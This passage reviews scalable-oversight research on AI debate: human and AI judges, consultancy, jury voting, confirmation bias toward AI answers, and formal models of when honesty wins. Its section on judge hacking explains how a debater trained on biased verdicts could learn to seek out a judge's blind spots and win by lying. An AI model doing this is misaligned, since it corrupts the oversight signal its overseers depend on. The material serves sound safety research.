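In the first session, only people paid for searching did significantly better than those without a reward (p = 0.035). A week later, that advantage had disappeared, and the people who had earned money or badges for correct ratings did better, though the differences were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.031).

The reversal is clearest when the results for money and badges are combined. Rewards for searching worked better than rewards for correct ratings by 0.26 points in the first session, but worse by 0.29 points a week later. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. With money alone, the differences are smaller and could be due to chance.

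Qian and colleagues interpret this as a difference between starting a habit and building a skill. They recommend paying people to check at first and rewarding accuracy later. But people rewarded for correct ratings found out immediately whether they had earned each reward, so they learned which posts were misleading. Four of the six posts in the second session were repeated from the first, so people may have remembered the answers, which a judge in a new debate couldn't do.

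Even people without rewards improved by 0.72 points over the week, more than the difference between any two groups in either session. Much of that improvement may have come from having seen the posts before, or from two new posts being easier.

Participants who had earned money for searching were the most likely to say they would search for images in future, and this was still true a week later. This is a promising sign for paying people to check, but it only shows what they intended to do. The experiment also counted a right-click on a picture as a search. That click opens the menu where a search begins, so a participant could collect the dollar without looking at any results.

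## Does debate correct mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar subjects, and do panels do better than single judges?

Some subjects give judges little reason to want a particular answer. If judges go wrong even on these subjects, a mistaken belief can mislead people without motivated reasoning.

María Victoria Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their ten topics included 3D-printed human organs, laboratory models of embryos, and computers that do a billion billion calculations a second. They wanted questions that had known answers, unlike many political disputes, and that ordinary people would have a hunch about but no expertise in.

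### Two groups of judges and five conditions

For each topic, the researchers wrote one true and one false general statement. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that people have built planes that fly at or above the speed of sound, and the false one was that nobody has managed to do so reliably.

They then wrote pairs of specific statements on narrower questions. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States held back the market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that it funded research into supersonic passenger travel and dropped the idea after deciding it wasn't viable.

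Each participant first chose between the two general statements. The researchers called those who chose the true one "grounded" judges and those who chose the false one "erroneous" judges. Participants then chose a specific statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading or taking part in three rounds of argument, they chose again. The false specific statements fitted the false general ones, so erroneous judges should usually have started with the wrong specific answer. Participants' general and initial specific answers matched 67% of the time.

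Some judges questioned a consultant. Others read a debate about the question they had just answered, and others read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. In the remaining two conditions, judges read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it with either other people or two AI models.

The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or rushed. They also kept the grounded and erroneous groups roughly equal in size, sometimes by randomly dropping responses from the larger one. Because this mix of judges was deliberate, the overall scores don't measure what the public knows.

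This table shows how often each group was right before and after the arguments. For the last two rows, "after" means after the debate but before any discussion.

| Condition | Judges | Grounded judges | Erroneous judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 60% → 58% | 38% → 34% |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 73% → 71% | 31% → 48% |
| Debate, later discussion with people | 127 | 66% → 73% | 30% → 48% |
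| Debate, later discussion with AI models | 105 | 65% → 67% | 33% → 40% |

### How much debate helped

Across both groups, accuracy among judges who read a debate about their own question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen of them switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, with 16 judges correcting an error and 18 giving up a right answer.

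The debate group's low starting point is a reason for caution, because a group that starts low through bad luck will tend to do better when it answers again. If 92 people guessed at random, though, they would do this badly only about 6% of the time.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because these judges abandoned 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones. Judges who were guessing again would have abandoned both at the same rate.

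The two discussion conditions provide a better estimate, since those judges read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before talking to anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one condition and 4 in the other. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of 324 judges rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 correcting an error and 25 switching from a right answer to a wrong one. The gain is about 10 points instead of 16, but it starts from roughly chance accuracy and is very unlikely to be a fluke.

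Most of the gain came from judges who had been mistaken. In the same three conditions, erroneous judges went from 28% to 44% and grounded judges from 65% to 70%. However, erroneous judges had more room to improve. None of the within-group changes that Carro and colleagues tested was significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

Judges who started out mistaken were still below 50% at the end in every condition. Motivated reasoning is an unlikely cause, because few people can have much at stake in whether the US Army is working on printed tissue or printed equipment. These judges may have needed more evidence, like Ana in the earlier example, and some may have found the wrong side's arguments better. An experimenter who found the same result on immigration might easily have blamed partisanship.

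### Was debate better than consultancy?

Accuracy rose significantly after debate but not after consultancy. This doesn't establish that debate was significantly better, because a significant change and a non-significant one can differ by an amount that chance would explain. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the two changes for human judges.

By a rough calculation from the reported percentages, final scores don't differ significantly between debate (57.6%) and consultancy (48.75%; p ≈ .25). Improvement does differ significantly (p ≈ .03), but only without a correction for multiple tests, and the debate group's low starting score helps it in this comparison. With all 324 judges who read a debate about their own question included, the difference is about 10 points in final accuracy and 13 points in improvement (p ≈ .1 for each).

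Debate is therefore probably better here, but this experiment doesn't establish that. The 10-point gap in final accuracy is more believable because it matches the one Khan and colleagues found with science-fiction stories.

Apart from the presence of an opponent, the conditions also differed in format and pay. Consultancy judges took part in a live exchange, while debate judges read a finished transcript. Pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate because the researchers adjusted it during the study. Higher pay might have attracted more careful people, though nothing in the results shows that it did.

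### Did the benefit carry over to related questions?

A judge who learns from one debate that supersonic airliners existed could use that knowledge when judging another question about them. If debate corrects general beliefs, one debate might improve many later verdicts.

Judges in the related-question condition scored 50.6% on their first question and 58.4% on the new one. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit "appeared to transfer", since the final score is close to the 57.6% for judges who were asked the debated question again. But 58.4% wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the before-and-after comparison involves different questions, which may not have been equally hard. The estimated difference between the two debate conditions was −0.8 points, but the data are consistent with anything from −15 to +13, so the benefit may have carried over fully, partly or hardly at all.

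### Confidence after debate and after consultancy

Judges became more confident after both protocols, but more so after consultancy. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although fewer than half of the judges' final answers were right. It rose from 58 to 68 after debate, with 58% of answers right. Hearing one fluent advocate apparently made judges feel that they understood the question better when they didn't.

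This matters if a developer uses confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. That method worked fairly well after debates. When Carro and colleagues combined judges from the debate and human discussion conditions, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. But only 28% of judges were that confident, so a developer who kept only their verdicts would discard most of the verdicts and might be left mainly with the easier questions.

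Judges who were less sure at the start gained about 4 points more from debate than judges who were more sure. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, debate would help less on subjects where people already have firm opinions.

### Statements that the researchers wrote themselves

Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements, and no specialists checked them. In the pair about supersonic aircraft, the supposedly false statement is quite close to the truth, because the American government funded the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this history could have been marked wrong for a sensible answer. Other pairs may be more clear-cut, but mistakes of this kind would lower scores, including the starting scores.

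Another design choice probably made debate look better than it would be in practice. The researchers told each debater to base its whole argument on the general belief that went with its side. The debater defending the false statement about American policy therefore had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. When its opponent pointed out that the Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, it replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

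A debater free to choose its own argument could have admitted that the Concorde flew and talked about the cancelled American project instead, which would have been much harder for a judge to see through. Making the liar defend something so widely known to be false is an easy test of the general claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges released in 2024 and 2025. Many of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so the researchers instructed some of them to hold either the true or the false general belief.

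Accuracy rose after debates for some models and fell for others. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy hardly changed, but debate seemed to push it further towards whichever belief it had been assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one.

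These assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for a person's beliefs. The model was instructed to answer from its assigned belief, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false answer may have been following the first instruction without weighing the evidence at all. Some small models' answers also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1, without an assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second.

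In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report more encouraging results with newer models. Debate beat consultancy on code, logic and maths problems once the judging model was capable enough. The value of debate for AI judges therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, and these results provide little evidence about human judges.

### The arithmetic of majority voting

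If one judge is right only 59% of the time, a developer could have several people judge each debate and use the majority verdict. The mathematical case for this comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. As Edelman (2002) states it in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, a majority vote will almost surely be correct if the group is large enough and every voter is more likely than not to be right.

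The simplest version assumes that judges make their errors independently, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P(3) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For any odd number n of judges, the formula is

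P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum covers every k larger than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three judges and 71% with seven. When individual accuracy is 40%, those figures fall to 35% and 29%. Voting strengthens the judges' existing tendency, so a panel does worse than a single judge when its members lean towards the wrong answer.

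Judges who read the same transcript won't be fully independent, because the same misleading phrase can fool several of them. A simple way to include this is to suppose that, with probability c, something in the debate leads all the judges to the same answer, which is right with probability p. Otherwise, they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability

P = c × p + (1 − c) × P(n).

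In this model, c is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. If p is 60% and c is 0.5, three judges reach 62% and seven reach 66%. No panel, however large, can do better than 80%, because half the time it is in effect a single judge. If c is 1, extra judges don't help.

Here the shared errors only limit the benefit of voting. When they are concentrated on particular questions, adding judges can make the verdicts worse, even if the average judge is right more often than not. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the other half, where a common misconception misleads them. One judge is right 60% of the time overall. A panel of three is right 97% of the time on the first half and 22% on the second, or 59% overall. A panel of seven is right 56% of the time overall, and a very large panel approaches 50%.

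### The case for juries of judges, and against

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has proposed debate-by-jury, which uses several judges instead of one. In a seminar abstract, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debate is vulnerable when a judge makes systematic errors, because the debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. If each judge has different blind spots, an argument that fools one will probably fail with the others.

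But Voudouris calls this only a partial remedy. It helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but it can amplify errors they share, as in the example with the common misconception. A debater trying to win would also have a reason to look for questions and arguments that exploit shared errors, since these could win every juror's vote.

Motivated reasoning could produce errors that judges share or errors that partly cancel. On a partisan question, seven judges who all hope for the same answer would tend to make the same mistakes. On a politically mixed panel, judges would hope for different answers, and some of their errors would cancel. Mixing the panel is less likely to remove the belief bias that makes people accept an invalid argument about steel hammers, because almost everyone has the same beliefs about hammers.

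*AI judges can make largely the same errors.* Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, asked small language models to mark solutions to maths, science and general reasoning problems, with the correct answers available to them. The best models marked about 89% of solutions correctly. Majority votes among three of them added only 0.06 points, whereas independent errors would have raised accuracy to about 97%, so the models were mostly wrong about the same solutions. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this overlap, since they would look like errors that every judge shared.

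People probably differ from one another more than these models do. *Judicial error by groups and individuals* compared people deciding criminal cases alone and in teams of three, and concluded that having more than one judge effectively reduces error.

### What voting added in the debate experiment

Carro and colleagues arranged people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact, rather than recruiting separate juries. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = .028). Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

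These 19-point gains overstate what voting contributes, because they compare panels before and after a debate, and most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Voting's contribution is the difference in accuracy between a panel and a single judge after the same kind of debate. The 324 individual judges were right 59% of the time, so voting added about 4 points.

That is almost exactly what the formula for independent errors predicts, since three judges who are each right 58.6% of the time should reach 62.8%. The match is encouraging but partly lucky. With only 72 panels, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the judges' errors could still overlap a good deal.

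Weighting votes by confidence was the best method in the experiment, but only narrowly. It was right in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for ordinary voting. Weighting helps only if judges who are right are also more confident, and here they were only slightly more so. After the debate, average confidence was 69 among judges who were right and 66 among those who were wrong.

The make-up of the panel affected accuracy far more than the method of counting votes. Ordinary voting was right in 83% of the 36 panels where most members were grounded and in 42% of the 36 where most were erroneous. If most of the public held the false belief, most randomly chosen panels would have an erroneous majority, and the average of 62.5% would be much too high an estimate of their accuracy.

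The arithmetic also shows why mixing judges could help. If three erroneous judges are each right 44% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote would be right 41% of the time. Replacing one of them with a grounded judge who is right 70% of the time raises this to 54%. A developer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which judges are grounded, but can still choose judges whose views differ before the debate.

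### Talking before the verdict

Juries usually discuss a case as well as vote on it. Carro and colleagues had small groups of people talk for 3 to 10 minutes in a chat room, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. After people talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

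Discussion, like consultancy, therefore made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate. This would undermine a system that uses confidence to decide which verdicts to keep.

Other research on groups is more favourable. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), cited by Carro and colleagues, found in *The wisdom of partisan crowds* that crowds remain accurate despite political bias, and that partisans became more accurate and less polarised when they influenced one another.

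The advantage of groups over individuals may not carry over to debate. Most research on crowds concerns estimates of quantities, where one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. A debate judge chooses between two answers, so two judges who make the same wrong choice can't cancel each other out. Debate judges have also just read the best arguments that two AI systems could offer, so a few minutes of conversation with other non-experts may add little.

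The strength of the bias probably matters too. Baccini and colleagues (2023) studied groups whose members favour their own side's arguments, and found that whether this hurts the group depends on how strong the bias is. Small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth.

Discussion clearly reduced accuracy in one of the experiments with AI judges, from 49% to 44%, when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict. In three-member panels of the same model that didn't have to agree, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Outnumbered judges with the true belief switched at least as often as those with the false one, so discussion spread the majority view whether or not it was right.

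More varied panels did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-member panels of different models, while panels of a single model showed no improvement. The judges on the varied panels also had different assigned personalities, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any method.

None of these panels, human or AI, faced debaters who were trying to exploit them. The researchers chose the statements that the debaters defended, so the debaters couldn't look for a question on which most judges would make the same mistake. The voting results therefore show how panels do on an ordinary mixture of questions. A panel could be much less reliable on questions that a debater chose because people tend to get them wrong.

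## Does it help when judges research an AI's answer themselves?

A simpler alternative to debate is to show a person the AI's answer and let her check it by questioning the AI or searching the web. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods, and people did no better with either than they would have by copying the AI's answers.

They started from an older, more encouraging result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult. Some were exam questions from the MMLU collection. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the whole story. On both kinds, people with the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone, and also higher than they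 did unaided, so they seemed to be catching some of its mistakes.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues suggest another explanation for the exam questions. A person may answer for herself when she knows the answer and copy the AI when she doesn't.

Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the AI is right 70% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. She gets everything she knows right and copies the AI on the other 60%. Together they score

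0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%,

which is 12 points better than the AI alone. If each question has four options and she guesses when she doesn't know, she would score 55% unaided. This is close to the real results, since Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 57% unaided on the exam questions.

The judge overruled the AI only on questions she could have answered without it. She was right to do so many times, which makes the 82% look like the result of oversight. On the other questions, where developers need scalable oversight, the AI was wrong 30% of the time and she accepted every mistake.

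If the judge knows a share k of the answers, and the AI gets a share r of those right, the pair beats the AI by k(1 − r). In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points. If a newer AI knows everything the judge knows but is no better on the rest, it scores 82% by itself and the pair still scores 82%, so the gain is zero. The judge can't correct any of the 18% of answers the AI still gets wrong.

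Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in Bowman and colleagues' transcripts. On the exam questions, people sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the story questions, where nobody could know the answer in advance, the number of messages made no significant difference.

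The pattern fits the answer-or-defer strategy, but people may just ask more about harder questions, whether or not they ask skilfully. The original data come from only four people, who each answered 100 questions. The strategy also can't explain why people beat the chatbot on the stories, where they may have made a real contribution by piecing the plot together better than the chatbot did.

Dividing the work can still help while people know things the AI doesn't. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Using the human ratings for just those sentences raised overall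 accuracy to 89.3%. This gain also depends on people being more accurate than the AI in some cases, and on being able to identify those cases.

### Questioning the AI

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects few people know anything about. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked without searching the web, and answered again. Half also read an AI-written argument for each answer, as in a one-round debate.

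People's first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the conversation, accuracy was 69% without the two arguments and 73% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying GPT-3.5's original answers would have given 75%, which is significantly better than the 69% but not the 73%.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why questioning the AI didn't help. GPT-3.5 had been wrong on 192 of the questions people received, and people got 72 of these right. But they also failed to get right roughly 100 of the 576 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, so they lost more correct answers by doubting the AI than they gained.

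In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the right one, so a person could succeed by agreeing with it, without overseeing it. In 40 others, people did check the AI, by catching it contradicting itself or working out the answer from several replies, but this would fail against an AI that is wrong but consistent.

Reading the two opposing arguments made people less trusting of GPT-3.5. They moved less towards its answer and were more accurate when it was wrong (p < .001). The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but the result is what one would hope for from debate. However, the probabilities people stated were slightly less accurate overall, because trusting an AI that is right 75% of the time usually improves accuracy.

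Each participant received £18.16. Half also knew they could earn £6 more if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 points more accurate on new questions. The offer had no significant effect, and nobody earned the bonus. This is a weak test of the effect of payment, because the bonus didn't depend on participants getting their own answers right.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

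In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time and let them search the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Experts helped to write or alter the questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine.

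For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be correct. They then read an answer and its reasoning from GPT-4, again a 2023 version, and revised their estimates. Next they searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using any AI chatbot, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 36 of the 48 were right. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

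A separate group of ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer.

| What people could use | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and web search | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer, web search and suggested questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Web search only | 73% | 12 points |

Copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. Each participant did about 16 hours of research and, on average, did no better than that.

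The suggested questions didn't help, perhaps because many were poor. Experts judged that only 39% of those accompanying GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The AI's answer also seems to have made people's judgments more alike. If everyone had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points. Among people who had only the answer and a search engine, it was 4 points, which means that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong, so voting would correct few of their errors. Among the ten people without an AI answer, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main groups, and two scored only 50% and 58%.

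These results give debate a harder baseline to beat than ordinary consultancy, in which a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores only 50%. In open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to defend, such a judge would score 75% here. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a leading model. They caution that their protocols were very simple and that little can be concluded from the results about scalable oversight in general.

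### Why did confidence in wrong answers rise?

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and on average they became more confident again after 20 minutes of research, even when the answer was wrong. The research still helped somewhat, since it raised the odds people gave the answer about twice as much when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

Motivated reasoning is an unlikely cause, because a freelancer has little reason to want GPT-4 to be right about Lojban. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 a question whatever they answered, but the other 39 earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to find GPT-4's mistakes. Those 39 also became more confident in wrong answers. The two groups had different instructions as well, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the bonus.

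Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias in favour of the AI's answer. Participants' notes fit this explanation. One participant became surer of a wrong answer after finding nothing that "specifically disputed" it. Another researched each suggested question to see whether the results agreed with the AI.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". That isn't a mistake in itself, because if a source is right 75% of the time, someone who knows nothing about a question should think its answer has about a 75% chance of being right. It's a bias to trust the source more than its record justifies. Automation bias can explain why people initially accepted the answer, but it doesn't so easily explain why research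 made them more confident.

People may also have overestimated how reliable their research was. Suppose a careful judge starts 75% sure of the AI's answer. She knows that her searches turn up an apparent contradiction for half of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, her confidence rises to 84% if she finds no contradiction and falls to about 38% if she finds one. So even without bias, she will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. Across all wrong answers, though, her average confidence falls to 61%.

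Participants' average confidence rose, so they were doing something worse than this, but it needn't have been confirmation bias. Suppose the judge's searches reveal only 10% of wrong answers, because surgery and contract law are hard to learn in 20 minutes, but she still believes they reveal half. Her average confidence in wrong answers then rises to about 80% because she treats the lack of a contradiction as stronger evidence than it is, even though she doesn't favour the AI's answer.

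Misleading search results would have a similar effect. GPT-4 learned largely from text on the web, so a mistake that is common online could appear both in its answer and in the pages people found when they checked it. They would mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. The experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so a few such cases could affect the results considerably.

The data can't separate these explanations. An experimenter could do so by randomly showing or hiding the AI's answer on the same questions. If people who hadn't seen it did much better on the 12 that GPT-4 got wrong, the answer would be the cause of the mistakes. If they made the same mistakes, the cause would be the subject or the search results. Telling some people that the answer came from a human would then help separate trust in machines from ordinary confirmation bias. The ten people who worked without an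 AI answer come closest to such a test, but the researchers didn't assign them at random and report only their overall accuracy, which has a margin of error of about 9 points.

The participants also recorded their screens, which could show whether they searched for support or for objections. Recchia and colleagues tried to train a language model to judge answers better using recordings from the two participants who were best at research, but they did not succeed.

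### Hiding which answer the AI prefers

In this experiment, people came to favour a belief they had got from the AI only minutes earlier. A debate organiser can keep a judge from forming such a belief. The same AI model often argues both sides of a debate, but it would usually favour one answer if asked directly. The organiser can hide that preference from the judge, give the debaters neutral names and randomise who speaks first. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal case as a judge who has no prior leaning and doesn't know which side the AI favours.

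Asking judges to give their own answer before they see the AI's is probably not enough to keep them from being misled. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to make their own decision before seeing its advice. But Recchia and colleagues' participants gave their own estimates first and still moved towards wrong answers.

Hiding the AI's preference deprives the judge of useful evidence, but a developer can add it back after the verdict. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who doesn't know its preference is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 82% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only 67% of the time, so the developer should still side with the AI but now knows that these answers most need another check. If the judge had seen the AI's answer and copied it, the developer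 couldn't have used her agreement as evidence that the answer was right.

An AI can also help without giving its opinion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of help on the sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Using these raters for the uncertain sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as raters gained practice, even this kind of help stopped making a difference, and the kinds that gave more of the AI's opinion did harm.

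Judges can sometimes guess what the AI would say, a problem Recchia and colleagues call implicit consultancy. If the question is whether an AI system shares its developer's goals, the judge can assume the system would say yes. She may already be inclined to believe the system because it has been right about so much else. Hiding the answer wouldn't help her, or a judge whose belief comes from her own politics or experience.

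## Why could a small bias in judges matter once AI systems are trained on their verdicts?

Most of the biases in these experiments are modest. Thaler's participants, for example, trusted messages that favoured their party about 9 percentage points more than those that favoured the other. In a single debate, a judge with a bias of that size would usually reach the same verdict as she would without it.

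Training changes the debaters in response to the judges' verdicts. If judges keep making the same mistake, a debater can learn to cause it. Researchers call this judge hacking.

### Five claims in a hundred

Suppose a judge correctly judges 95 of the 100 claims that might come up in a debate. She gets the other five wrong whenever someone argues for the false side, perhaps because she badly wants that side to be true. An auditor who checks her verdicts on randomly chosen claims will find that she is about 95% accurate.

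Suppose a debater is defending a false answer and can choose which claim to rest its case on. If it chooses at random, it wins 5% of the time. If it can first consider 20 randomly chosen claims and predict the judge's reaction to each, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that she gets wrong (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Training can do this search gradually. The odds that an untrained debater picks one of the five weak claims are 5 to 95. If each round of training doubles those odds, the probability rises to 63% after five rounds (odds of 160 to 95) and 98% after ten. The same judge would still score 95% in the same audit, but she now gets almost every debate against this liar wrong. A debater free to choose its answer would do better by lying than by telling the truth.

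A second judge is right only 80% of the time. She is less accurate than the first judge, but her verdicts are a better training signal because her errors are random and equally likely on every claim. A debater that lies wins 20% of the time whichever claim it chooses, so it gains nothing by searching for claims she tends to misjudge, and it would win far more often by arguing for the true answer.

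The doubling in this example is invented, and real debaters can't always move an argument wherever they like, because the question limits what is relevant and the opponent also influences where the argument goes. But the example shows why an average error rate can't settle whether honesty is the best strategy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* presents its results as evidence about average rather than worst-case robustness, because its debaters couldn't choose what to defend.

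The distinction also affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one proposed safety case for debate requires the protocol to supply a reward signal that developers can trust. A 95% score on randomly chosen claims isn't enough to show that the signal is trustworthy.

### What the judge has to be like for honesty to win

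Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out when the truth is a debater's best answer. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of facts, and the right answer to a question is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know all the facts give answers a₁ and a₂. They then take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has revealed N facts. The judge updates her belief by Bayes' rule and ends with a belief b. The first debater's score is

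u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|,

and the second debater's score is the negative of this. A debater therefore does well by giving an answer close to what the judge will end up believing. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula, so it affects the score only through the judge.

Suppose both debaters argue as well as possible, one trying to raise b and the other trying to lower it. The judge's final belief will be one of two values, L or H, depending on which of them speaks first. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debater's best answers are exactly those between L and H. If the true answer is f, the largest error that can result is

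max(|L − f|, |H − f|).

The truth is the only best answer when L and H both equal f, that is, when the judge ends up believing the truth after hearing the best case each side can make. By default, Kovařík and Carey require this in every possible state of the world. They also define a weaker standard, which only requires the error to be small on average, but a judge could meet it and still have the five weak claims.

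Even an unbiased judge can fail the stricter test if the debate is too short. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the question is whether a bridge passed all four of its inspections, and it did. The judge initially gives the bridge a 50% chance of passing each one. If each debater has two turns, the honest one reveals two passes and the other changes the subject. The judge's belief that the bridge passed all four is now 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the judge favors "no". With four turns, the honest debater could reveal all four passes and win.

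Every statement in this example is true. The liar wins by filling its turns with irrelevant facts, and the judge in the model draws no conclusion from what a debater leaves out. A real judge might wonder why the "no" side never named a failed inspection.

Bias can cause the same failure when there is plenty of time. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong prior belief. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, her final odds are

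final odds = prior odds × F / A,

where F is the combined strength of the best N arguments for a claim and A is the combined strength of the best N against it.

Suppose a claim is true and the judge's bias halves her prior odds that it is. If the debate would leave an unbiased judge at 3 to 1 in favour of the claim, the biased judge ends at 1.5 to 1 and still gets it right. If it would leave an unbiased judge at 1.5 to 1, the biased judge ends at 0.75 to 1 and gets it wrong. A small bias therefore reverses the verdict only in close debates. A random sample may contain few of these, but a debater defending a false answer has a strong incentive to look for them.

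Kovařík and Carey's model has no term for what the judge wants. Even so, they warn that the failures they found in worst-case worlds might become normal with a biased judge. A wrong prior changes the odds once, but a motive like Ben's in the earlier example could affect how the judge weighs every argument.

### People who are paid to be believed

These arguments assume that speakers will notice a listener's bias and use it. Thaler (2023) tested this assumption in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*. He recruited American social media users and paired senders with receivers on twelve political topics, such as whether crime got worse or better under Donald Trump. Each question had two possible answers, and the receiver stated a prior belief about which was correct.

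The sender learned the correct answer and chose whether to send the receiver the true answer or the false one. Senders could base this choice on the receiver's prior belief, and some also knew the receiver's party. The receiver then rated how likely the message was to be true. Thaler randomly assigned some senders to earn more when receivers rated them as truthful, while the other senders' pay didn't depend on the ratings.

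The reward for being believed increased the rate of false messages by 7.3 percentage points (standard error 2.5), or 34%. The extra false messages came from cases in which the truth went against the receiver's party. Senders who could earn the reward were 7.1 points more likely to send a false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did (standard error 3.2). Senders who couldn't earn the reward showed no such pattern, so a wish to please people doesn't explain it alone.

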